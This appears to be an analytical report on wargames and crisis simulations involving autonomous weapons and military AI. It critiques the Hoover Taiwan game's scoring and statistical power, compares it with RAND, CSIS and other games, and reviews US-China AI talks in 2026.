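A more ambitious idea is an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. The best-known model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for warships and aircraft operating close together. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, held a workshop on the idea in 2023. *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, by an attendee from the charitable organisation Founders Pledge, describes the workshop. A fund run by Founders Pledge had given CNAS $100,000 for the project, so the attendee was not a neutral observer.

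Thomas Shugart and Paul Scharre led a discussion of a draft CNAS paper about crises in the Indo-Pacific five to 15 years ahead. The paper covered all uncrewed craft, including remotely piloted ones, because the difference between remote control and autonomy lies in the software, which a rival cannot verify from a distance. That scope is sensible for a treaty but doesn't help much with attribution, because after a misfire the victim still couldn't tell whether a remote pilot had fired.

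The paper and the discussion raised several possible rules:

- marking or signalling how autonomous a craft is
- telling the other side when autonomous craft enter a disputed area
- keeping them out of certain areas altogether
- sharing information about accidents and near misses
- declaring a "shoot second" policy, under which armed autonomous craft return fire but never fire first

The last rule might make a first shot rarer, and it would give the accused state a public standard to point to. But a victim that had believed the promise might be angrier if a weapon fired first. Two autonomous craft that only return fire could also start a fight if one mistook a harmless event for a first shot.

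Jacquelyn Schneider then ran a scenario exercise set in 2030. In the scenario, China is holding live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands, a disputed group in the South China Sea. The United States sends ships and aircraft to support the Philippines, and both sides deploy large numbers of autonomous systems. The participants, who included current and former officials, military officers and AI experts, split into groups and imagined how the crisis might unfold with different confidence-building measures already in place.

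The exercise resembled an experimental wargame, with the measures as the treatment. The Founders Pledge account reports only that it uncovered several areas for improvement in the paper. The account does not give any group's decisions or results, or mention random assignment. There may have been only one group for each set of measures, so a calmer outcome could have been due to the people in the group. The exercise was a reasonable way to find weak points in a draft, but it is not evidence that an autonomous incidents agreement would prevent escalation.

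A proper test could use the two-team game described above. Half the pairs, chosen at random, would play with an incidents agreement in force and half without one. The designer would then compare the victims' estimates of intent and their responses across the two groups. The designer would need both measures because an agreement might lower suspicion without changing behaviour, or the reverse.

### US-China talks in late 2026

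Official talks have moved quickly in 2026 after a slow start. American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. The meeting focused on military uses, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, but the delegations were mismatched, with technical experts on the American side and political and foreign-policy officials on the Chinese side. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel ended after the administration changed in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

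In May 2026, shortly before President Donald Trump visited Beijing, Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler argued in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* that the United States and China should extend their talks to conventional weapons. They gave the example of a collision between the two countries' autonomous drone ships, and said that exchanging views could help each side tell accidents from intended uses. They also acknowledged the objection that China has a poor record of keeping bilateral promises, such as a 2015 deal on cybersecurity.

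Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to open a government dialogue on AI. The two governments held the first session during trade consultations that September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, after a summit in Washington, they announced a channel for AI-related incidents and a plan to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

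It is unclear whether the incident channel would handle a misfire. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described the channel as a way to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving either side's AI models, but that public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Because the channel grew out of trade talks, it may not connect the naval officers who would know what a weapon had done.

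The military memorandum looks more relevant. Officers from both countries met in Washington on November 2 and 3 to discuss crisis communications. The Pentagon's account, carried in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), mentions additional channels and faster ways to communicate but no signing. Later that month, the two militaries met in Shanghai and reviewed how they had followed their existing rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). The draft paper at the 2023 workshop found that the 2014 US-China memorandum on such encounters seems to leave uncrewed vessels out of its definition of military vessels.

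Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi on keeping AI under human control and guarding against its safety risks, but does not mention a military agreement. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

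The agreement might not apply to the accident in the Hoover game, because a ship's automatic defences firing on a patrol boat would probably not count as a "major" military action. If it did apply, it could make an honest explanation harder to give. A government that blamed an algorithm for a pilot's death would be admitting that it had broken its promise to keep a person involved. If it said that a person had approved the shot, the other side would have more reason to think the shot was deliberate.

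## Scoring the moves and reading the Taiwan Strait results

The fullest public account of how people played the Hoover Institution's Taiwan Strait game is still *Human vs. Machine*, an article comparing people with language models. The first version, published in the proceedings of a 2024 conference on AI and ethics, covers 107 players in 21 teams. A later version covers 214 players in 48 teams. In both, Lamparth and colleagues use the human results mainly as a baseline for the models and leave out much of what a reader interested in the people would want to know.

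The Hoover Institution told players in 2023 that any results would appear in an academic journal or another public outlet. No separate article on the human games seems to have appeared as of early December 2026.

### What the three treatments did

For each of the three treatments, the researchers tested whether chance could explain the difference between teams that received one version and teams that received the other.

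| Treatment | First version (21 teams) | Later version (48 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated accuracy of the weapon | No effect, but a "tendency" towards one | No effect |
| Crew training | No effect | No effect |
| China's posture | Effect | Effect |

The article does not give the size, direction or margin of error for any of these human results, or identify which orders or responses the researchers tested. The finding on China's posture therefore means only that teams responded differently when China claimed control of Taiwan's airspace than when it called for calm. They may have chosen more military action, less diplomacy or something else.

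The choice of statistical test matters because teams could tick 13 boxes in move two. If the researchers tested each box separately at the usual 5% threshold, and the boxes were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. The effect of China's posture appears in both versions of the article, which is mildly reassuring, but the 48 teams presumably include the original 21, so the second result is not an independent test of the first.

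In the conference version, Lamparth and colleagues reported that accuracy showed "a tendency of an effect" that was not statistically significant. They dropped this remark from the version with 48 teams. A real effect usually becomes clearer as a study grows, so the omission is slight evidence against accuracy having mattered.

The accuracy treatment was weaker than the posture treatment. Accuracy took up a single line of the briefing, while China's posture changed most of the news in move two. The results therefore don't show that national security experts care more about an adversary's intentions than about a machine's reliability. A fairer comparison would make the accuracy treatment just as vivid, for example by describing a test in which the weapon nearly sank a ferry.

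### The missing counts

The article does not report the share of human teams that put the weapon on auto-fire in move one. This would be the most useful number from that move because it would give a rough estimate of how often leaders might delegate in such a crisis, which is the first term in the calculation of accidental escalation. The charts show only how much more or less often language models chose each order than people did. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, chose auto-fire more often than the human teams, but the charts don't show whether the human figure was 5% or 40%.

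Lamparth and colleagues state that their data are on GitHub, except for information that would compromise players' privacy. Still, a report on a game should print the number of teams that chose each order under each treatment. With 48 teams and 20 boxes over the two moves, a one-page table would be enough.

The script does not specify which setting the weapon was on when it misfired, but a diagram in the conference version shows the president choosing "full automatic fire mode". If the organisers told players this, the players were reacting in move two to a weapon that fired by itself.

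### How the aggressiveness score works

To summarise each team's choices in one number, the researchers labelled every action either aggressive or de-escalatory and calculated:

score = (aggressive actions − de-escalatory actions) ÷ all actions

If "all actions" means all those the team chose, the score runs from −1 to +1. Move two has 14 codes, made up of the 13 boxes and the heading "military action", which covers three of them. Twelve codes count as aggressive, and only diplomacy and economic incentives count as de-escalatory. Deterrence, defence, and foreign and domestic intelligence all count as aggressive, with the same weight as an invasion.

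This produces some strange rankings. The table leaves out the code for the heading.

| Response in move two | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence only | (1 − 0) ÷ 1 | +1.00 |
| Deterrence, diplomacy and foreign intelligence | (2 − 1) ÷ 3 | +0.33 |
| Invasion and diplomacy | (1 − 1) ÷ 2 | 0.00 |
| Invasion, diplomacy and economic incentives | (1 − 2) ÷ 3 | −0.33 |

A government that holds its position, talks to Beijing and gathers information gets a higher aggression score than one that invades and talks. Counting the heading as an extra aggressive action would raise the scores to 0.50 and 0.33 respectively. The first government would also score higher if we divided by the number of actions on the list instead of the number chosen.

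A deterrent deployment can cause inadvertent escalation, which is an argument for giving deterrence some weight when scoring aggression, but not the same weight as an invasion.

The score for move one has a different fault. You cannot tell from it whether a team trusted the machine, which is the main thing the move was designed to find out. Lamparth and colleagues count the order to fire at nearby Chinese vessels as aggressive, along with all three settings for controlling the weapons: auto-fire, human approval of the machine's targets, and full human control. They count the three orders to hold fire as de-escalatory. A team that ticks only "human decides target/human decides firing" therefore scores +1, the maximum, while a team that chooses auto-fire and also ticks "hold fire unless fired upon" and "hold fire without approval from President" scores −0.33.

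Scores from the two moves are not comparable. Move one lists four escalatory actions and three de-escalatory ones, while move two lists twelve and two. A team that ticked boxes at random would therefore average (4 − 3) ÷ 7, or 0.14, in move one and (12 − 2) ÷ 14, or 0.71, in move two. It would seem much more aggressive after the accident even though it had not changed. Any team that chooses five or more actions in move two also gets a positive score, because at most two of them can be de-escalatory.

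The researchers acknowledge that the classification is subjective, and they use the score only to compare people with language models. This is a reasonable but partial defence, because the comparison can still mislead if people and models tick different numbers of boxes. It also does not help a reader who wants to know how aggressive the human teams were.

### Better ways to score a game

A designer could avoid most of these problems by recording three results separately: the setting the team chose for the weapon, the most forceful action the team authorised, and whether the team took any step to calm the crisis. If a team invaded while also pursuing diplomacy, the record would then show both instead of a zero.

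The second result needs a ranking of actions from mild to severe. Several people with relevant experience could each rank the actions before the first session, and the designer could publish how closely the rankings agreed. If half of them put a cyber operation above a naval deployment and half put it below, the report should avoid conclusions that depend on that order. Fixing the ranking in advance also prevents the designer from choosing, even unconsciously, a ranking that produces the most interesting result.

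Ticked boxes also don't record what an action involved, but the response plans and desired end states that Hoover's teams wrote could supply this detail. Two readers who did not know which treatment a team had received could mark whether its plan included an admission of fault, an offer of compensation or a threat. Written plans also show combinations of moves that a single score would hide. In the George Mason University game, for example, the human committee declined to defend two Taiwanese islands by force but sent escorted ships through a Chinese blockade, according to Jaffer and Jones.

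### Aggression from one move to the next

Lamparth and colleagues used the same classification to test whether teams behaved consistently. Human teams that were aggressive in move one had a 94% probability of being aggressive in move two (margin of error 86% to 100%). For teams that were de-escalatory in move one, the probability was 65% (50% to 78%). The researchers interpret the gap as a sign that hawkish teams tend to stay hawkish.

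Because 12 of the 14 codes count as aggressive, a team that picked three at random would have a positive score about 97% of the time. The 94% figure is therefore no evidence that nearly all of these teams wanted to fight, since many could have scored positive by deterring China, gathering intelligence and talking.

The 65% figure is more informative. If "aggressive" means a score above zero, about a third of the de-escalatory group scored zero or less in move two. A team could score that low only by choosing four or fewer actions, at least half of them diplomacy or economic incentives. Most of the teams that did so probably responded with restraint.

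But some of the gap might come from how teams filled in the form. A team that ticked only "hold fire unless fired upon" in move one would count as de-escalatory. If it also ticked only one box in move two, it could score zero or less much more easily than a team that ticked six. Comparing teams that ticked similar numbers of boxes would show how much this matters.

Margins of error this narrow would normally require about 45 teams in the de-escalatory group and 34 in the aggressive group, or 79 in total, but only 48 played. The researchers may have counted a team in both groups if it ticked both kinds of order, or they may have counted something other than whole teams. Either way, the two percentages probably do not describe two separate sets of teams.

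Even a clear gap would not show that an aggressive first decision causes a second one. The same people made both decisions, and a team with a forceful chair would probably choose aggressively both times. To test for a causal effect, a designer would have to assign the first decision at random, for example by telling some teams that their predecessors had already authorised auto-fire.

### What 48 teams can detect

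Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. The power of the Hoover game depends on how many teams received each version and how common the choice in question was. Assume an even split, with 24 teams on each side, and a choice that about half of all teams make. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between the two groups would vary by chance, is then:

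standard error = √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 24 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 24) ≈ 0.144, or 14.4 percentage points

The usual test counts a difference as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, which here is about 28 points. But a true effect of exactly 28 points would reach that threshold only about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the observed difference as to enlarge it. To reach the threshold 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

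smallest effect detected 80% of the time = (1.96 + 0.84) × 14.4 ≈ 40 percentage points

If 50% of teams with the less accurate weapon chose an order, about 90% of teams with the more accurate one would have to choose it for the game to reliably detect the difference. Smaller differences would usually go undetected.

| True difference between the groups | Chance that 48 teams detect it | Teams needed to detect it 80% of the time |
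|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 11% | 784 |
| 20 points | 28% | 196 |
| 30 points | 55% | 88 |
| 40 points | 79% | 50 |

With teams the size of Hoover's, 196 teams would require nearly 900 people, about four times as many as took part. The first version of the study, with 21 teams, could reliably detect only differences of about 61 points or more.

Questions about combinations of treatments are harder still to answer. For example, to test whether accuracy matters more when the crew is well trained, the researchers would have to compare the effect of accuracy among the 24 teams with a well-trained crew to its effect among the other 24. The two effects would have to differ by about 80 points for the game to detect the difference reliably.

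Low power also makes the one positive result likely to exaggerate the true effect. If China's posture really changed some response by 20 points, the difference would be significant in a game of this size only if chance had enlarged it to 28 points or more. If Hoover publishes the size of the effect, a larger study would probably find a smaller effect.

### What "no effect" can mean

A null finding may establish little. Suppose, as an invented example, that 13 of the 24 teams with the more accurate weapon chose auto-fire, compared with 11 of the 24 with the less accurate one. The difference of 8 percentage points is not statistically significant, and the margin of error runs from 20 points lower to about 37 points higher. The data are therefore compatible with a moderate drop in trust, no change or a very large rise.

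Effects in that range could matter a great deal. If better test results raised the share of governments willing to use auto-fire from 40% to 60%, the risk of accidental escalation would rise by half, as long as the weapon's error rate and the response to errors stayed the same. A game with 48 teams would miss an effect of that size about seven times in ten.

A 60-point swing would have shown up almost every time, so stated accuracy was probably not the deciding factor for most teams. This finding is about the briefing Hoover used. It does not show that leaders ignore test results, or that a navy could field a less accurate weapon without changing how officials use it.

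The calculation also assumes that about half the teams made the choice. If auto-fire was rare, the game was even less able to detect a fall in its use. If two of 24 teams chose auto-fire in one group and none did in the other, the difference would be far from significant, even if accuracy had eliminated the choice completely. This is another reason the missing counts matter.

Averages can also hide a real effect of the accuracy figure. One team may find 95% accuracy reassuring, while another thinks about the one assessment in 20 that will be wrong. If the figure made some teams bolder and others more cautious, the effects could cancel out in the average even though every team had taken it seriously. Detecting this would require notes on the discussions, not just counts of ticked boxes.

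The language models that played the same scenario did respond to stated accuracy, but each model played 80 games. Finding an effect for the models but not for people therefore does not prove that people care less about accuracy. To show that, the researchers would have to test the difference between the two effects directly.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, on randomised crisis games held in early 2023, should be read with similar caution. Varying what experienced players knew about a rival's level of AI had "no observable effect" on their strategy. Without the number of games and a margin of error, readers can't tell whether this is good evidence of no effect or too little evidence to draw a conclusion.

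### Getting more from the same players

Recruiting 196 teams of experts may be impossible, but a designer can learn more from 48 teams. One inexpensive method is to have each player read the briefing and privately record a preferred order before the team discusses it. Because the players haven't yet influenced one another, 214 players provide close to 214 independent observations. The smallest difference the game could reliably detect would fall from about 40 points to about 19. The private answers would show only what individuals prefer, so the designer would still need each team's decision. Comparing the two would also show whether discussion makes people more or less willing to trust the machine.

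Another method is to ask each team, after it has recorded its decision, whether it would have chosen differently if the weapon had been 75% or 99% accurate. Each team serves as its own comparison, so differences in temperament between teams cancel out. But the question reveals what the study is about and encourages players to give the answer that sounds sensible. It also has to come after move two, because asking it earlier could affect how the team responds to the accident.

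### The session from the Chinese side

Joshua Keating reports in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* that when Hoover reversed the roles in autumn 2025, the groups that used the weapon kept a human in the loop however dangerous the crisis became, despite assurances about the weapon's reliability. The aggressiveness score would not have reflected their caution, because it gives human approval of the machine's targets the same value as auto-fire.

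The groups' unanimity is stronger evidence the more groups there were, but Keating does not give the number. If each group had a 50% chance of choosing auto-fire, two groups would both refuse it 25% of the time, and four would all refuse it about 6% of the time. The groups also heard the same presentation at the same event, so something the organisers said could have influenced them all in the same direction.

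The session had no comparison group with a less accurate system, so it cannot show whether 95% accuracy made players more or less cautious. It also cannot show that people are more cautious when they play China, because the American version used different players and was mostly run two years earlier, and the article does not report its auto-fire counts.

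## What other games with human players found

Every team in the Hoover Institution's Taiwan game has to deal with a machine that has killed people. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) studied the reverse, people destroying a machine. Other researchers have run games about fleets of autonomous craft, uncertainty over a rival's AI, and new technology in nuclear command. The designs differ too much to pool the results, but some of these games include comparisons that Hoover's lacks.

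### Shooting down a drone

Lin-Greenberg tested whether a government responds less forcefully to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. Seven teams of people with military experience each acted as planning staff at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to write a plan for its commander.

In the scenario, the United States has an ally called Dakastan, whose neighbour Katunia backs armed groups in a territorial dispute. A Katunian missile brings down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft inside Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage falls on Katunian soil. The aircraft was a Predator drone for four of the teams. For the other three, it was a crewed MC-12, and all four people on board died. Dakastan and Katunia are fictional so that officers could speak freely.

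All three of the crewed-aircraft teams recommended a military strike, and none of the four drone teams did. Suppose the crew made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended a strike in any case. There are 35 ways to choose three teams from seven, so random assignment would have put all three in the crewed-aircraft group only about 3% of the time. Chance is an unlikely explanation, but seven teams are too few to give a good estimate of the size of the effect among officers in general.

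All four drone teams responded to the loss. One moved its flights further from the border and wanted diplomats to condemn the attack. Another planned to give future drones a fighter escort and threatened to strike if Katunia fired again. The third sent a diplomatic protest, raised the alert level of American forces and flew another reconnaissance mission. The fourth staged a show of force near the disputed region. The crewed-aircraft teams also tried to limit the damage, for instance by targeting aircraft hangars or a single missile site. But two sent troops into Katunia to recover the bodies, which could have led to a second fight.

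Lin-Greenberg calls this pattern "remote-controlled restraint" and proposes two mechanisms. The first is instrumental, in that leaders retaliate partly to prevent further harm and try to keep the response in proportion to what they have lost. Losing a cheap, replaceable drone gives them little reason to destroy the other side's air defences. The second is emotional, because deaths make people angry and angry people accept more risk. A colonel on a crewed-aircraft team said that "the gloves are off", while players on the drone teams joked about the drone having no pilot.

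Notes on the discussions support both mechanisms, but the teams spent most of their time on instrumental concerns. The drone teams also worried more about looking weak than Lin-Greenberg had expected. They looked for a way to discourage the next attack without killing anyone.

The crewed version of the game differed in two ways, since there were people on board and they died. Lin-Greenberg separated these factors in a survey of 158 US military officers. Some read that a rival had shot down a drone, and others that it had shot down a crewed aircraft whose pilot had died, been captured or been rescued. They then chose one of five responses, from doing nothing to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, officers chose a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft even when the pilot survived. They seem to regard an attack on a crewed aircraft as more serious in itself, whatever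 happens to the crew. The rescue case is the strongest evidence for this, because the rival had done no lasting harm to anyone.

Real incidents fit the pattern. Russia publicly ignored Turkey's downing of a Russian drone in October 2015, but it bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria after Turkey shot down a Russian jet a month later. In 2019, Iran destroyed an American navy drone worth $130 million, more than seven times the price of an MC-12, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. President Donald Trump said a person on board would have made a big difference. These cases also differed in ways unrelated to the crew, which is why the game's random assignment is useful.

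The game is limited as evidence about AI-enabled weapons because a person flies a Predator by remote control and Katunia meant to shoot it down. The results show how officers react to losing a machine, but not to a machine making a mistake.

### A Pacific crisis with autonomous fleets

The RAND game dealt much more directly with AI-enabled weapons. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND described a future crisis in which China is the strongest power in the region, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance it, and every side has AI and autonomous systems. Wong explained in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the question was whether a crisis can escalate at machine speed if machines make decisions that fast.

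A detailed account by Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation follows the game move by move:

1. China declares that it will impose its will on the region. An American cyberattack cuts a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision-support system, with little effect because the carrier does not depend on it much.
2. The United States and Japan hold exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy. China only watches.
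3. On the advice of its AI, China sends a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans cannot see the point of this, and the blockade fails.
4. China turns to unrestricted submarine warfare and sinks an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies send aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shoots down uncrewed ones.
5. The allies decide that China has gone too far and sink a crewed Chinese submarine. These are the first deaths.
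6. China fires missiles at the allied fleets, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdraw out of range, and China declares victory.

The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next. Wong recalled that the organisers had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy one another without anybody caring. Wong said the first human deaths "really raised the temperature" and the game was different afterwards.

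RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, but the sequence of moves only partly supports this. Misunderstanding seems to have mattered at least as much as speed, since the Americans had time to puzzle over the lone destroyer and still could not work out what it meant. The two most dangerous steps, sinking the submarine and launching the missile attack, also look like choices people made after earlier losses. The autonomous systems were imaginary, so a person or a rule must have decided what they did.

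The findings on signalling are more useful because they concern the players' own behaviour. Players changed the autonomy settings of their weapons to show resolve, much as a government might raise the alert level of its forces. Giving software control of a weapon can signal commitment because it makes backing down harder. But a rival cannot see a software setting, and the exercises around the Senkakus drew no visible response. RAND adds that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. A side that switches its weapons to full autonomy as a warning could therefore become less able to recognise that the warning had worked.

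RAND also found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, even though replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment to an ally. Lin-Greenberg's result suggests that a rival may hesitate to attack a crewed ship because killing Americans would put Washington under pressure to respond. Losing a drone creates less of this pressure, so the loss is less likely to cause escalation, but a rival is also more tempted to attack.

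According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account, RAND considers escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines are exposed to enemy fire, because someone can intervene and no one dies when a machine is lost. It considers escalation most likely when machines make the decisions and people are exposed. In RAND's game, the United States and Japan were closer to the safer arrangement, while China relied heavily on AI for decisions and still had crews at sea.

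Under the safer arrangement, the allies kept reacting to China's moves and ended up withdrawing. A navy that expects to lose the initiative this way may not adopt the arrangement, however much it reduces the risk of war. The idea that it is safer also rests on one game, in which each side had its own arrangement of people and machines and its own group of players. Bolder players on the Chinese side could have produced much the same result. To separate the two explanations, RAND would have had to run the game again with the arrangements swapped.

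### Not knowing how much AI a rival has

In its randomised games of early 2023, CSIS studied how far a rival has built AI into its armed forces, intelligence services and decision-making. This is less visible than a weapon, and leaders who do not know it might overestimate the danger and act more aggressively.

The 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, took part in two exercises. They advised Green State in a crisis with Purple State, a nuclear-armed rival, over Green's ally Orange State. Purple followed a hidden script that escalated over three rounds from political pressure to limited missile strikes and then to widespread conventional attacks, including attacks on Green's early-warning radars. The players were randomly split into two groups, one that had an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities and one that knew Purple had AI but not how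 Purple used it.

In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24 that CSIS had rated from 1 (mildest) to 6. The average rating did not differ significantly between the groups. But players without the estimate chose more responses from the middle of the scale (23 choices at level 3, compared with 14 in the other group) and fewer at level 1 (four compared with ten). CSIS thinks they were probing Purple to find out what it could do. The sample was small, though, with only a third as many players as choices.

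In the later rounds, players rated the risk of their own military response on another six-point scale, from no risk to a large nuclear attack on civilians. Again the groups did not differ significantly. But with 14 or 15 people in each group, the game could reliably detect a difference between the group averages only if it was about as large as the typical difference between individual players. The result therefore rules out a huge effect on perceived nuclear risk, but not a moderate one.

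CSIS also predicts that AI will lead states to attack their rivals' "battle networks", the linked sensors, communications, software and weapons that an armed force fights with. The game is weak evidence for this. CSIS required every player to name a layer of Purple's network to attack, so nobody could choose to leave it alone, and the choice of layer did not differ significantly between the groups.

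The players' reasons are still informative. Those who had the estimate leaned towards attacking the software that supported Purple's decisions, hoping to slow the crisis down and prevent retaliation at machine speed. Those who lacked it leaned towards attacking Purple's weapons, since a missile launcher is a useful target whatever software controls it. Some players also worried that attacks on communications would cut Purple's AI off from new information, leaving Purple's leaders with outdated advice. An attack meant to weaken the enemy's forces could then lead to inadvertent escalation by also worsening the enemy's judgement.

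Only one result was statistically significant. In the third round, players who did not know how Purple used AI recommended a more forceful conventional response, while the others preferred limited strikes that left Purple a way out. The first group argued for "escalating to de-escalate", which meant striking harder to make up for what they did not know.

This result justifies a larger study, but not much more. CSIS made at least six comparisons between the groups, which gives about a 26% chance of at least one false positive if the tests were independent and no real differences existed. The players also discussed the crisis in separate rooms, apparently two per exercise, and one persuasive advocate of a stronger blow could have changed the result for a whole room. The study may therefore have had closer to four independent observations than 29.

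### Trusting technology that nobody has tried

Two games about nuclear command offer some evidence of how far people trust new technology in a crisis. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes one of them, a tabletop exercise run by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Policy experts and AI researchers together advised the leader of an invented country that was adding AI to its nuclear command system. Over several rounds, the AI went from combining data to supporting decisions and suggesting targets.

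The players trusted human advice more than machine advice, although the organisers did not measure by how much. Some players said that officials have learned how much to doubt a human intelligence report but not how much to doubt an algorithm. Others replied that people may overestimate how accurate human intelligence is. AI researchers questioned whether the systems in the scenario were realistic, while policymakers distrusted systems they found hard to understand. If policymakers' distrust comes mainly from unfamiliarity, it could fade as they get used to AI, even if the systems do not improve.

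The players kept the systems on despite distrusting them. Some wanted to use the crisis to test the systems' accuracy, even though they were not comfortable relying on them. A crisis is a poor time for such a test because it offers few chances to check the systems' answers, and automation bias could lead people to follow those answers despite their doubts. Players also suggested telling the adversary that the systems were still under development, which the adversary could not easily confirm.

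The exercise had no comparison group, and the AI researchers raised technical questions that officials alone might have missed. Wehsener and colleagues think the results would probably have been very different without the researchers. Real decision-makers might therefore be less sceptical than these players.

The other game was far larger. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) analysed 115 teams, with 580 players, from the International Crisis Wargame. Each team led a nuclear-armed state through two crises, the second much more severe than the first. The researchers randomly varied whether the team had a new cyber weapon against the enemy's nuclear command system and whether its own system was vulnerable to one. Teams read that the weapon had a high probability of success, but that it would work for an undetermined time and might not remain available for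 long.

In the first crisis, 45% of the teams that had the weapon and no vulnerability of their own used it. In the second, 82% of those teams used it, as did 92% of the teams that had both the weapon and the vulnerability. Just over 30% of the teams that did not have the weapon still included it in their plans for the second crisis, often as the main element.

The researchers interpret this as overconfidence. In a later essay, *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, lead researcher Schneider writes that players facing a crisis with no good way out "wished away the uncertainty". Players who knew little about nuclear strategy did this the most.

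Teams had no new evidence about the weapon between the two crises, so better information cannot explain the rise from 45% to 82%. The rise does not necessarily mean that they trusted the weapon more, either, because a leader who expects a nuclear attack may reasonably try something unreliable when the alternatives look worse. The researchers had also told the teams that the weapon would probably work, so using it was not obviously a mistake. The teams that invented the weapon for themselves are stronger evidence of overconfidence, since no briefing had told them it would work.

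Many players on the vulnerable teams said that the vulnerability made them more restrained with nuclear weapons, because they doubted that their own would work. They took the enemy's cyber weapon as seriously as other teams took theirs. Some tried to get around this doubt by giving launch authority to lower-level commanders or to automated systems. Those who chose automated systems gave up some human control and relied on one untested technology because they were worried about another.

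Players doubted AI advice in one game but were eager to use a cyber weapon in the other, and the difference may lie in what the technology offered. Leaders may not like a decision aid's advice, and they can consult a human adviser instead. The cyber weapon offered a way out of a nuclear crisis, which nothing else on the list did. In Hoover's game from the Chinese side, the groups that used the weapon kept a human in the loop, so players could also get most of the benefit without full trust. A harder test would give players an AI-enabled weapon that works only on auto-fire and a threat they cannot stop without it.

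### How the games compare

| Game | Players and runs | What varied | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone shootdown | 28 players in seven teams | Whether the aircraft had a crew | Strikes from none of four drone teams and all three crewed-aircraft teams | Few teams, and no live opponent |
| Autonomous fleets in the Pacific | One game with several sides | Nothing | Losses of machines led to human deaths, then to a missile attack | No comparison group |
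| Uncertainty about a rival's AI | 29 players in two exercises | Whether players had an estimate of the rival's AI | No significant difference in perceived nuclear risk; stronger conventional response without the estimate | Few separate discussions and several statistical tests |
| AI in nuclear command | One exercise | Nothing at random | More trust in human advice, but willingness to leave the AI on | No measure of the gap in trust |
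| Cyber weapon against nuclear command | 580 players in 115 teams | Whether teams had the weapon, a vulnerability, both or neither | Most teams with the weapon used it in the severe crisis | Briefing promised a high chance of success |

The clearest effects came from changes that players could hardly overlook, such as four dead colleagues or a weapon that might disable the enemy's nuclear forces. Technical estimates of a rival's AI in the CSIS games and of the weapon's accuracy in the Hoover games had much less visible effect, though both studies were too small to detect moderate effects.

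None of the five games varied whether a person or a machine fired the shot, the factor that matters most for accidental escalation.

### Losing a machine and being shot by one

Lin-Greenberg's results suggest that machines can calm a crisis, while the American and Chinese experts in the Track II role-play feared that a machine that killed a pilot would make one worse. Both could be right, because his results concern attacks on machines and their fear concerned an attack by one. Sorting the games by who fired and what was destroyed shows which combinations researchers have tested.

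| Loss | A person fires | A machine fires |
|---|---|---|
| Only a machine | Drone shootdown: none of four teams recommended strikes | RAND's early moves come closest, but with no comparison group |
| Human lives | Crewed-aircraft shootdown: all three teams recommended strikes | Hoover's misfire and the Track II role-play, with no matching human shooter |

The comparison within the first column is fair and shows that teams react more strongly when people die. That alone could explain why a misfiring weapon is so dangerous. To find out whether teams react more or less strongly to deaths when a machine is involved, a designer would need to compare the two cells in the bottom row, with the same scenario and number of casualties.

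Lin-Greenberg's two mechanisms, anger and the need for protection, suggest that such a comparison might find less desire for revenge when the victim's government believed a misfire was an accident, because anger depends partly on intent. But that government would still need to protect its ships, which remain within range of a faulty weapon that may fire again. Even if it fully accepted the explanation, it could therefore decide to destroy the weapon or push the other fleet back.

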